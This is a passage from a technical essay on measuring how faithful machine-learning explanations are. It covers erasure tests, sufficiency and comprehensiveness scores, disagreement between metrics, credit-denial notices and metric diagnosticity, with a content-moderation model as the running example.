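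Jacovi and Goldberg's examples are systems in which a selector highlights words and a predictor decides from those words alone. The selector could make the decision itself and encode it in the positions of the highlighted words. To test this, they trained a classifier on the positions of the highlights in film reviews, without the words. For one system, the classifier predicted the decision correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this doesn't prove that the predictor used the signal, only that nothing prevents it from doing so.

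Hase and colleagues apply the idea to erasure. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its training data to treat as evidence. But if that data contained no erased text, the model's response to it depends on other things. One is the model's prior, the tendencies its design and settings give it before it learns the task. Another is the random seed, a number that determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

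Their example is a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. It is built on BERT, a language model originally trained largely by filling in masked words. To erase a word, the researcher replaces it with BERT's mask token, the symbol for a hidden word. Every comprehensiveness score then depends on the model's output for the mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment training. Two models trained from different random seeds could agree on every real word but differ on the mask token. Suppose both give "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one gives the mask token 0.90, the comprehensiveness of "excellent" is 0.05. If the other gives it 0.20, the score is 0.75.

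### Ways of removing text

The amount of damage depends on how the researcher removes the text. The table compares five methods that Hase and colleagues tested, using the address in the post as the example of erased text.

| Method | What the model receives | Assumption behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The post with the gap closed up | The shorter sentence is normal enough, and the changed positions of later words don't matter |
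| Mask token | A special symbol for each missing token | The model treats the symbol as "unknown" |
| Attention mask | The original positions, with the address hidden from the model's attention | The model can cope with hidden positions |
| Zero vector | A row of zeros in place of each token's numerical representation | Zeros mean "nothing" to the model |
| Sampled infill | Several versions with words that another model guesses, with the outputs averaged | The guesses don't restore the evidence or add new evidence |

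Each assumption can fail. Sampled infill looks the most natural, but a language model completing "She lives at" may well write another address. A label such as "[address removed]" is also normal English, but it reveals to the moderation model that the post contained an address.

To compare the methods, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two tasks. They removed random words and measured how much accuracy fell, reasoning that the least unusual inputs would reduce it least. The mask token and the attention mask did best. For BERT on film-review sentences, the zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. For RoBERTa on the same task, deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask. Sampled infill was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

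The result for infill is weaker evidence against the method than it seems. For the other methods, Hase and colleagues combined the predictions from ten random selections of words, which makes it more likely that the model receives the important ones. They used only one selection for infill because it was so slow. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how strange an input is, since a fluent infill can turn a negative review into a positive one. The comparison between the mask token and the zero vector avoids the first problem and still shows that the choice of method matters.

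### Training on erased text

Hase and colleagues' own solution, Counterfactual Training, adds a copy of every training text that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, with the original label. A model trained on many such copies should learn how well the remaining words predict the label. For example, a moderation model might learn that a post with its address hidden and the word "lives" still visible usually deserves removal. Feng and colleagues instead train the model to be less certain about nonsense inputs.

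Across six datasets, Counterfactual Training lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 0.7 points on average. It raised accuracy on erased inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores also changed a lot, and the table shows some of them in hundredths of probability. The SNLI task is to identify how one sentence relates to another, and the BoolQ task is to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage.

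| Method of finding a rationale | Sufficiency, SNLI, standard training (lower is better) | Sufficiency, SNLI, Counterfactual Training | Comprehensiveness, BoolQ, standard training (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, BoolQ, Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 52.02 | 36.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 16.80 | 12.20 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 | 29.87 | 15.46 |
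| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| Parallel local search | −1.65 | 14.16 | 72.78 | 47.80 |

Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each token along a path from a blank input to the real one. Anchors searches for a few words that almost always preserve the prediction. Random search tries many random selections of words and keeps the best. Parallel local search, which Hase and colleagues introduced, improves ten random selections by swapping words.

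On SNLI, Anchors gave much more sufficient rationales than LIME for the standard models, but less sufficient ones after Counterfactual Training. Changing how a model is trained can therefore reverse the ranking of two explanation methods. For the standard models, a long enough random search found selections of words that left the model more confident than the full text did. After Counterfactual Training, even the best random selection left the model's confidence 15 points lower than the full text did. Hase and colleagues conclude that good scores are easier to get when inputs are unfamiliar to the model, because some selections push its confidence to an extreme.

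Counterfactual Training may also have changed the scores by teaching the model to use evidence from more of the text, since it rewards the model for finding the answer in whatever words remain. Erasing any one part would then matter less, and the lower comprehensiveness would correctly describe the changed model. The comparison averages over ten seeds, so it doesn't measure how much the scores vary between seeds. Hase and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their training eliminates the influence of the seed and the prior.

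Madsen and colleagues check the remedy more thoroughly. Usually only 12% or 15% of tokens are masked when models like BERT are first trained, while erasure tests can mask up to 100%. Madsen and colleagues therefore mask a random share of tokens, from 0% to 100%, in half of each training batch. Before trusting an erasure test, they use a statistical test to check whether the model's internal activity on the erased inputs differs from its activity on randomly masked validation texts. A difference is a clear warning that the inputs are unfamiliar to the model, but finding none doesn't prove that they are familiar.

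*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) also uses random masks in training, which avoids the leak in ROAR because the masks don't depend on any explanation. In tests on explanation methods that had deliberately been made worse, it recovered the correct ranking better than earlier metrics did.

These approaches answer most of the objection for a platform that trains its own moderation model, as long as it deploys the model it tested. A platform that rents a model can't use them. If it tests a specially trained copy instead, it runs into the same problem as ROAR.

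### What counts as missing

Even if every input were familiar, researchers would still have to decide what it means for the rest of the post to be missing. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish three kinds of sufficiency, all of which ask whether the verdict stays the same:

- Under baseline sufficiency, the rationale preserves the verdict when a fixed value, such as the mask token, replaces everything else.
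- Under probabilistic sufficiency, it preserves the verdict with at least a chosen probability when the rest varies at random.
- Under robust sufficiency, it preserves the verdict for every possible replacement within some set.

The same rationales can do well under one definition of sufficiency and badly under another. For a BERT model classifying film reviews, Bassan and colleagues found that 89.1% of the rationales from the Anchors method were sufficient when random words replaced the rest of the review, but only 39.6% were when mask tokens replaced it. Another method, SIS, scored 89.0% with random words and 97.9% with mask tokens, so it seems far better than Anchors only when mask tokens are used. SIS also kept about 23% of the review on average, compared with about 1% for Anchors, so the comparison doesn't hold length constant.

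Bassan and colleagues also trained models to output a sufficient rationale with each prediction. In one negative review, the model trained with mask tokens picked words such as "don't" and "off", while the one trained with random words picked longer phrases such as "really hard" and "wandering off the tv". Longer phrases make sense with random words, which might otherwise suggest a positive review.

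When a principle has exceptions, this choice can change the result. Suppose the moderation model applies a privacy clause like Meta's perfectly. The address may be enough for "remove" when mask tokens hide the rest of the post. But it can't be robustly sufficient if the possible replacements include an appeal to find a missing person last seen at that address, because the clause allows such posts. Failing the robust test would then be a sign that the model follows the clause. A researcher needs to choose the meaning of "missing input" that fits the claim under test, and report it with the score.

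### An empty rule field

The objection also applies when someone erases the privacy clause itself. A guard model that works from supplied policies normally has a policy in its prompt, so an empty "Policy" section is unusual. The model's output is then a default verdict, which may come from treating the empty section as permission for everything, as an invitation to use its own judgement, or as something else.

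Erasing parts of an input can push a model towards a default answer and so distort erasure tests. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour was still visible. Masking pushed the classifier's predictions towards "healthy" in general. Sridhar, Xue and Wong measure this bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class on whole inputs and on inputs with randomly erased parts.

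Their correction adjusts the model's raw output scores with a simple linear formula and leaves the model itself unchanged. They fit the formula so that verdicts on erased inputs match verdicts on whole inputs as closely as possible. The correction consistently reduced the bias, including for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model tested on medical exam questions. They take this as evidence that the bias is often superficial. The method requires access to the output scores, and they warn that other kinds of model may be harder to correct.

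In a multiple-choice exam, missing words shouldn't make one answer letter more likely, so correcting a shift towards one letter makes sense. But in moderation, a model should usually remove a post only if it contains something forbidden, and deleting half the words of many posts will delete some of the forbidden content. A shift towards "keep" is then partly correct, and a formula that cancelled it would hide a real effect of erasure. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly point out that, with highlights, the absence of evidence for every other class can itself signal the remaining class.

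Giving a model an official way to handle missing information doesn't ensure a neutral response either. XGBoost, a widely used method for data in tables, accepts blank entries by design. Sridhar and colleagues found that relying on this feature made the bias worse on two medical datasets. A prompt template that allows an empty policy field might do no better.

A model that reads every rule correctly can still seem to ignore some of them. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* that erasure can turn different inputs into the same text. If two reviews differ only in their last word, "good" in one and "bad" in the other, erasing that word makes them identical, and the model must give both the same verdict. In at least one case, the erased word will therefore seem to have had no effect on the verdict.

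The same thing happens with rules. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.92 to "remove" under a clause that forbids home addresses and 0.95 to "keep" under a clause that permits them. Erasing either clause leaves the same prompt. If the model's default on that prompt is "remove" with probability 0.90, erasing the prohibition gives a comprehensiveness of 0.02. Erasing the permission lowers the probability of "keep" from 0.95 to 0.10, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.85. The model followed both clauses, and the scores differ because of its default.

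### Controls and replacement rules

A researcher can separate the loss of the clause from the oddity of a blank field by filling the field with other text, which plays the same role as the random control. Suppose the probability of "remove" falls from 0.92 to 0.40 when the field is blank, but only to 0.82 when the field holds a clause of the same length about selling concert tickets. Then about 0.10 of the 0.52 drop came from losing the privacy clause in particular, and the rest came from having no rule at all.

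Matching the new clause's length to the original's keeps the prompt length and the post's position the same, but it can't make the new clause neutral. A ban on selling tickets may suggest a strict platform and push the model towards "remove", or suggest that only ticket sales matter and push it towards "keep". A rule from a different domain, such as a library's rule about overdue books, is less likely to affect how the model views the post, although it looks odd in a moderation prompt. Using a few dozen rules and looking at the spread of results is safer than relying on one.

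Shuffling the words of the privacy clause keeps its length and vocabulary, but the clause no longer states a rule. If the probability of "remove" stays at 0.91, the model may be responding to words like "private" and "residential" rather than applying the rule, though it might also have worked out what the clause says from the jumbled words. If the probability falls, the cause could be the loss of the rule or the garbled text itself. Shuffling is therefore most useful alongside a test that uses a well-formed rule of the same length.

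The most direct way to avoid broken text is a rule swap, which replaces the governing rule with another well-formed one, such as "Users may post private residential addresses." The model still has clear instructions, so its response is less likely to be arbitrary. Ge and colleagues recommend editing over erasure for similar reasons. Under their metric, an explanation scores higher if changing the features it names often flips the prediction and if small changes are enough. On models simple enough for each feature's true importance to be known, their metric matched that importance more closely than established metrics did.

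However, comprehensiveness measures how much confidence the model loses without the privacy clause, while a swap tests whether the model would follow a different clause. Replacing the privacy clause with a permissive one takes away a reason for "remove" and adds a reason for "keep", so the swap combines two effects. If a model removes every home address by default but obeys explicit permission to keep one, the swap would flip its verdict even though the privacy clause had added almost nothing to the original decision. A swap that doesn't flip the verdict is also ambiguous if another clause in the policy, such as one on harassment, still requires removal.

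### The case for unnatural inputs

Some researchers reject the assumption that test inputs should look natural. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat a model's inputs as causes of its output. They argue that to find out what one input does, a researcher should set it independently of the others, as in an experiment, even if the resulting combination never occurs in the world.

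In one example, two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with the same probability. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. If a researcher hides the first feature and fills it in with the value that normally accompanies the second, the original value comes back and the model seems to depend on the second feature. With this infill, the Shapley value, a standard measure that averages a feature's contribution over every order of adding features, gives the second feature a score of 1/4 or −1/4. Filling in the hidden value without using the second feature gives the correct score of zero. Similarly, if an address is erased from a post, an infill that keeps the post realistic may put an address back and make the original one look unimportant.

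The example also bears on Hase and colleagues' complaint about the random seed. When two features always match in training, a model that uses the first fits the data as well as a model that uses the second, and the seed may decide which one results. An unnatural input, in which the features differ, shows which model the researcher has. If one seed produces a moderation model that relies on the clause and another produces one that relies only on the address, the platform needs to know which it is using, so the seed's influence is part of the finding.

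Janzing and colleagues' argument is weaker as a defence of mask tokens and blank rule fields. In their approach, every feature still takes a value that occurs in real data, and only the combination is new. A mask token, however, may be a value the model has never learned to interpret for the task. In that case, the output still shows how the model responds to the masked input, but it is poor evidence of how the model uses addresses or clauses.

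The random control is another defence, but it corrects only for damage that is about the same for all deletions. The damage also varies with the kind of text. For a model that Chrysostomou and Aletras trained on long film reviews, random tokens had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.16 on similar reviews and 0.27 on single sentences about films. A platform therefore can't run the control once on long posts and apply the result to short ones.

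The simplest reply is often to erase text in a way that leaves a normal post. Deleting the whole sentence that contains the address, instead of only the address, usually leaves a post that someone might have written, and the model will have seen many posts without addresses. This answers most of the objection for comprehensiveness, although the deleted sentence may have contained other reasons to remove the post, such as a threat. It helps less with sufficiency, because an address on its own is still an unusual post.

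A platform that can't retrain its model can also erase the address in several ways, by deleting it, deleting its sentence, or replacing it with the address of a town hall. If the probability of "remove" falls by a similar amount each time, and by much more than under matched controls, a quirk of one method is unlikely to explain the fall. If only the mask token produces a large fall, the score probably reflects the effect of the mask token more than the model's reliance on the address.

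## The objection that the metrics contradict one another

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict even when every erased input resembles the model's usual inputs. For example, a post might give an address and threaten the resident, so that the privacy clause and the harassment clause each justify removing it. The model cites the privacy clause. It gives "remove" a probability of 0.95 if the prompt contains either clause or both, and 0.10 if it contains neither.

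Keeping only the privacy clause leaves the probability at 0.95, so sufficiency is 0, a perfect score. Erasing only the privacy clause also leaves it at 0.95, because the harassment clause is still there, so comprehensiveness is also 0, the same as for a clause with no influence.

The pattern reverses when the verdict depends on two clauses. Suppose one clause forbids sharing private information and another defines home addresses as private information. The model gives "remove" a probability of 0.95 with both clauses and 0.10 with one or none, and it cites only the ban. Keeping only the ban lowers the probability by 0.85, and so does erasing only the ban. Both scores are therefore 0.85, which is very good for comprehensiveness but very poor for sufficiency.

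| How the clauses combine | What the model cites | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | One clause | 0 | 0 |
| Both are needed | One clause | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Either is enough | Both clauses | 0 | 0.85 |
| Both are needed | Both clauses | 0 | 0.85 |

All of these scores are correct. When the clauses overlap, the privacy clause was enough for the verdict but wasn't needed for it. Citing both clauses gives ideal scores in both cases, which hides how the cases differ. If the platform repealed one clause, the post would still come down in the overlapping case and would probably stay up in the other. A researcher can only find that out by scoring each clause separately.

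### A reversal within one model

The two scores can also rank two explanations of the same decision in opposite orders. Suppose a post has three parts:

- A: "14 Mill Lane."
- B: "Anna, a nurse, lives here alone."
- C: "It's the old post office on the green."

The model gives "remove" a probability of 0.95 for the whole post, 0.90 for A alone, 0.40 for B alone, 0.90 for B and C together, and 0.50 for A and C together. These numbers are invented but plausible. An address alone looks private, but an address followed by a remark about an old post office could be a note on local history. B and C together identify Anna's home without the street number.

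As a rationale, A has a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and B has 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. Lower is better, so A is much better on sufficiency. B is much better on comprehensiveness, because erasing B leaves A and C and causes a fall of 0.45, while erasing A leaves B and C and causes a fall of only 0.05. If one explanation method picks A and another picks B, which method ranks higher depends on the score used.

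Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two metrics rank-non-equivalent when a reversal like this is possible. That is, for some model score and some input, the metrics rank two explanations of the same output in strictly opposite orders.

Shanklin and colleagues show that the reversal can occur without a feature like C, which lowers the probability when it appears next to A. Their example has four features, and adding one never lowers the model's score. Each of three explanations gives every feature an importance score. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two features with the highest importance scores. A third metric, infidelity, is the average squared difference between each feature's importance score and the fall in the model's score when that feature alone is removed. The table shows the results,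 rescaled so that the model's score for the full input is 1.

| Top two features in the explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation is the best on exactly one metric. The explanation that ranks features 1 and 2 highest perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, yet keeping only those two features preserves just 5% of the score. However, a single reversal is enough to make two metrics rank-non-equivalent, so the proof does not show how often reversals happen with real models.

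### Three choices in every metric

Shanklin and colleagues then ask where such metrics differ. They write each one in the same form:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega; s)\right]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $x$ is the input and $s$ is the model's score for the output under study. The formula contains three choices:

- The comparison, $\nu$, determines which altered inputs $\omega$ the researcher sets against the original.
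- The assessment, $\ell$, determines which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
- The aggregation, $\mathcal{A}$, determines how the researcher combines the assessments into one number.

Comprehensiveness for the address uses a single comparison, the post without the address, so there is nothing to aggregate. Its assessment is the fall in the probability of "remove". AOPC uses the same assessment but makes comparisons at several lengths and averages the results. Sufficiency changes both the comparison and the assessment. It uses the address alone, and a higher probability of "remove" gives a better score.

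Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published metrics in this form and proved that each rewritten version ranks explanations in the same order as the original. The metrics fall into three groups.

| Group | Metric | What the researcher changes | What counts in the explanation's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | The input, by random perturbations | The importance scores predict the size of each change |
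| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all of one size | Sets with more total importance cause larger falls |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | The rationale | A large fall |
| Dependence | AOPC | The top-ranked features, at several lengths | A large average fall |
| Dependence | PGI (prediction gap on important features) | The top-ranked features, by random noise | A large change in either direction |
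| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | Everything except the rationale | A high remaining score |
| Retained support and invariance | Insertion AUC | A blurred image, by restoring the top-ranked parts step by step | A fast recovery of the score |
| Retained support and invariance | PGU (prediction gap on unimportant features) | The features outside the top ranks, by random noise | Little change |

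Metrics can also conflict within a group. Suppose the model again cites the sentence about the resident's consent, and altering that sentence raises the probability of "remove" from 0.92 to 0.97. The rise counts against the citation on comprehensiveness but in its favour on a metric like PGI, which ignores the direction of the change. Someone who only wants to know whether the sentence had an effect should ignore the direction too, but a removal notice that gives this sentence as a reason for removal would be wrong.

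### An incomplete requirement

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible explanations for why the metrics disagree. The first is that faithfulness is a contested concept, like fairness, and researchers who use different metrics have rival ideas of what it is. The second is that these researchers all want to measure the same quantity, and the disagreement is measurement error. The third is that the requirement that an explanation accurately reflect the model's behaviour is incomplete, and each metric completes it differently.

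They defend the third account. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a rationale doesn't make one. "Because of the address" can mean that the verdict depended on the address or that the address was enough for it. A list of importance scores is just as ambiguous, since people can read it as a prediction of what changing each feature would do, as a ranking, or as a way to select a few features. The right reading has to depend on how the explanation is used. This develops Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier proposal to test explanations against the causal story that people take from them.

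The case against measurement error as an explanation is convincing for the examples above, because 0.05 and 0.45 are exact answers to different questions and more careful measurement would not reconcile them. Measurement error does occur elsewhere. Two researchers may both want to know what happens without the address, but get different results because one uses a mask token, the other deletes the address, and one of these inputs is unfamiliar to the model. Shanklin and colleagues accept this and leave open whether the choice of replacement is part of the claim or part of the measurement.

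Their case against calling the concept contested is weaker. They argue that all eight metrics share a standard of accuracy, the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. But their framework only admits metrics with that standard, so it leaves out tests that change the model itself. They also acknowledge a possible rival view, on which an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it. Their argument therefore shows that people who already accept a behavioural standard have plenty of room to disagree, but not that everyone should accept such a standard.

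One of the tests in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's weights so that it unlearns the knowledge in a step of its chain of thought, then checks whether the answer changes. About 95% of the chains of thought that passed this test also counted as faithful on tests that alter the text. This overlap suggests that the two standards often coincide in practice, at least in that direction.

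### What a setting can settle: credit denials

A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements this duty, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The US consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and amended other parts of the regulation in 2026, but this requirement still applies.

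Shanklin and colleagues use as their test case a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later tried to patent. They chose it because it came from industry and was not purely academic. The procedure groups related data into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with the profile of an approved applicant. It then uses a version of the Shapley value to divide the difference in their scores among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

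Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure for writing explanations also contains a metric. Among notices of the same length, it always picks the one that scores highest on a variant of faithfulness correlation that replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the approved profile's values. A lender that adopts the procedure therefore also adopts a definition of "principal reason", perhaps without noticing.

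The purpose of a denial notice helps in choosing the profile to compare the applicant with. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and it should help the applicant see where the application fell short. Both aims favour a profile just above the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a profile, although its published illustration uses a very favourable one, at the 75th percentile of every predictor. The regulation gives some support for a near-threshold profile, since one of its example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. But its other example compares the applicant with everyone who applied, and the regulation requires no particular method.

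How to treat factors that work together remains an open question. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 points by themselves, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. (The points are log-odds, so separate effects can be added.) The Shapley method gives each of the two interacting factors 2 points, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would remove all 4 points. If the figure for credit use is a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

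The most sufficient notice and the most comprehensive notice also differ in this example. The four factors add 9.5 points of risk in total. A notice naming late payments and inquiries is the most sufficient, because those two factors on their own preserve 5.5 points, more than any other pair. The most comprehensive notice names late payments and either interacting factor, since correcting those two would remove 7 points.

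A lender can't solve the problem by always choosing the factor whose correction would help most. As with the overlapping clauses, if either of two bad factors is enough to trigger the 4 points, correcting only one changes nothing, so the penalty is attributed to neither, even though one of them must have caused it. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule for this case. They conclude only that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking needs to explain why dividing up joint effects should decide what the applicant learns. They also leave the procedure's assessment and aggregation for future work, so the case study covers only one of the three choices.

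### How often metrics disagree in practice

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, measured disagreement between metrics on explanations that models write in their own words. They tested GPT-4o mini, two Llama models and a Mistral model, all fairly old by now. One of their datasets consisted of 310 multiple-choice questions about common sense from ECQA. They scored each explanation with two metrics.

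The faithfulness score from LExT, a 2025 framework by Shailya and colleagues, averages three tests. The first has the model write questions based on the explanation and checks whether the explanation answers them. The second has the model rewrite the explanation to support a different answer and checks whether the model's own answer changes. The third removes words that the model named as important and checks whether the model reports that it no longer has enough information.

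The other metric is a self-consistency test that Madsen and colleagues published in 2024. The model edits its explanation as little as possible to make it support a specific alternative answer. It then answers the question in a new session, with the edited explanation in the prompt. The original explanation counts as faithful if the model switches to that answer.

On ECQA, the two metrics disagreed on whether an explanation was faithful in 48.3% of cases on average, ranging from 35.8% for Mistral 7B to 54.2% for Llama 70B. The average over six datasets was 50.4%, about the rate at which two coin tosses would disagree. Which metric rated the explanation faithful depended on the dataset. On school maths problems, it was LExT in 119 of about 129 conflicts per model, but on questions about causation it was LExT in only 32 of about 102.

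Part of this disagreement comes from a cut-off. LExT produces a number between 0 and 1, and Dhaini and colleagues turned it into a label by calling an explanation faithful if its score reached the 75th percentile for that dataset and model. If one metric labels 30% of explanations faithful and the other labels 80% faithful, their labels must differ on at least half of the explanations, even if both metrics rank them identically. So the 48% figure shows that the labels are not interchangeable, but comparing the rankings would reveal more about the metrics themselves.

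Dhaini and colleagues recommend treating the disagreement as measurement uncertainty, but they also think the metrics capture different aspects of faithfulness. The second view seems closer to the truth, because an explanation can answer every question derived from it without having influenced the decision.

Agreement between the metrics wouldn't prove much either, since rewriting an explanation tests how the model responds when it reads one. Suppose the moderation model removed the post with the address because of the threat but cited the privacy clause. Someone edits the explanation to say that the address belongs to a public office, and the model reads the edited version in its prompt and answers "keep". The privacy citation passes the test, even though the model removed the post because of the threat, which the test never examined.

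Metrics can also conflict when developers train on one of them. Sun and colleagues trained three models to write chains of thought that score well on a single metric, then measured their scores on the others. One metric inserts a mistake into the reasoning and rewards a model whose confidence in its answer falls. Another paraphrases part of the reasoning and rewards a model whose confidence stays the same. Training on inserted mistakes worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. A model that responds more to its own reasoning apparently also responds more to harmless changes of wording. Across four metrics that alter the reasoning text, training on one improved another in 96 of 144 cases, so the metrics overlap considerably but aren't interchangeable.

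A common test for written reasoning adds a hint to the prompt and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that omitting the hint does not always mean the reasoning is unfaithful. Whether it does depends on the claim being tested. An explanation that omits an influence is incomplete, but the factors it does mention may still have affected the decision.

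Other results show much more agreement. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, compared how metrics rank explanation methods. AOPC, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation, which come from three different groups in Shanklin and colleagues' table, correlated strongly with one another. Infidelity correlated with none of the other faithfulness metrics and was statistically unreliable. However, these rankings are over whole datasets, so two metrics can favour the same explanation method on average and still disagree about the citation in a particular removal notice.

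Metrics that score the same alteration tend to agree. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) altered chains of thought in several languages and scored each alteration in three ways. Every pair of scores had a correlation of at least 0.67. The change in probability and the change in its logarithm ranked the cases almost identically, with correlations between 0.92 and 1.00. This suggests that metrics disagree more because of the choice of comparison than because of the choice of formula, although the study covers only one family of alterations.

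### Unfit for use, or unfit without a claim

Explanation methods often give different explanations of the same prediction, and researchers hoped that metrics would resolve these disagreements. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) warned that the field lacked reliable, general-purpose metrics for doing so. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) found that metrics for models of tabular data also correlated poorly with one another.

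They also found that PGI's rankings could change with the number of features perturbed. They applied one explanation method to a spam-detection model, using several reference points, and perturbed the most important features with random noise. One reference point came out best when they perturbed up to 11 features, another between 12 and 41, and a third beyond that. They note that no theory determines how many features to perturb.

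Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, drew the most sceptical conclusion, that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use. They tested four metrics, including infidelity and a version of AOPC, on decision trees, which predict by checking one feature after another. Because the checks are visible, they treated explanations derived from them as perfect. None of the metrics gave the scores expected for a perfect explanation, and the best was off by 30%.

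That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues marked each pixel that the tree checked on the way to its prediction and weighted it by a measure the tree uses to choose its checks. The result accurately describes the path through the tree. Infidelity, however, tests whether the weights predict how much the output changes when someone alters the pixels, which these weights were never meant to do. The test may have found a mismatch between two claims that are each reasonable. The experiment still counts against applying any metric to any explanation and treating the result as a measure of faithfulness.

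The sceptics have a stronger case with Barr and colleagues' spam model. If a ranking changes when a researcher perturbs 12 features instead of 11, and there is no reason to prefer either number, the ranking is of little use. Fixing the claim first helps only if the claim is specific enough to fix the number too. It also doesn't show that a metric measures the claim well. That requires evidence such as diagnosticity, which is how often a metric ranks a more faithful explanation above a less faithful one.

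The contextual answer is better for the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because both scores are true and a platform can say which it needs. In the example of the post with an address and a threat, the notice cites only the privacy clause. If the platform is claiming that this clause was enough for removal, the right test is sufficiency, and the citation passes. The citation fails on comprehensiveness, which is the right test if the platform is claiming that the post would have stayed up without the clause. A user who wants to repost needs to know something closer to the second claim, namely whether the post would stay up without the address. It wouldn't, because the threat would get it removed again.

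Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to give the ground it "relied on", and when two clauses overlap, that phrase can reasonably be read as either claim. The main danger of the contextual answer is that this freedom lets a platform choose its claim after seeing the scores. It could then defend an overlapping citation by reporting sufficiency, and a citation of half a rule by reporting comprehensiveness. An outsider would have little reason to believe the result unless the platform stated the claim and the metric before running the test and published both scores.

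## Tests of the metrics themselves

Even a metric that fits the claim may not work. Its scores can't be compared with the model's real reasons because those are hidden, and Sun notes that faithfulness therefore has no gold standard that anyone can observe directly. *SIFT* (2026) names two substitutes: cases built so that the researcher knows what decided the answer, and expert audits of the model's reasoning. An earlier approach used explanations made of random numbers, which are easier to produce.

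### Diagnosticity

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, ask only whether a metric can put two explanations of the same decision in the right order. They define the diagnosticity of a metric $F$ as

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than explanation $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that the metric scores $u$ as more faithful. A perfect metric has a diagnosticity of 1, and one that chooses at random has 0.5.

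The definition needs pairs whose true order is known, which is the original problem again. Chan and colleagues therefore settle for pairs in which $u$ is very likely to be the more faithful one:

$$D_\varepsilon(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid P(u \succ v) > 1 - \varepsilon)$$

They prove that this differs from $D(F)$ by less than $\varepsilon$. To make the less faithful member of each pair, they give every token a random importance between 0 and 1, so in the post with the address, "hello" might rank above the street name. The other member comes from a real explanation method, such as LIME, integrated gradients or word omission, which erases each word in turn and records the fall in probability. The random numbers don't depend on the model, so the real explanation should nearly always be more faithful. The estimate of diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which the metric scores the real explanation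 as more faithful.

Chan and colleagues drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers, BERT and a simpler convolutional network (CNN). The table gives averages over the datasets.

| Metric | What it checks | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in confidence without the top tokens | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
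| Sufficiency | Fall in confidence with only the top tokens | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | Whether confidence tracks importance as tokens return one by one | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation | Whether erasing more important tokens lowers confidence more | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Decision flip, fraction of tokens | How few top tokens must go before the verdict flips | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
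| Decision flip, top token | Whether erasing the top token flips the verdict | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

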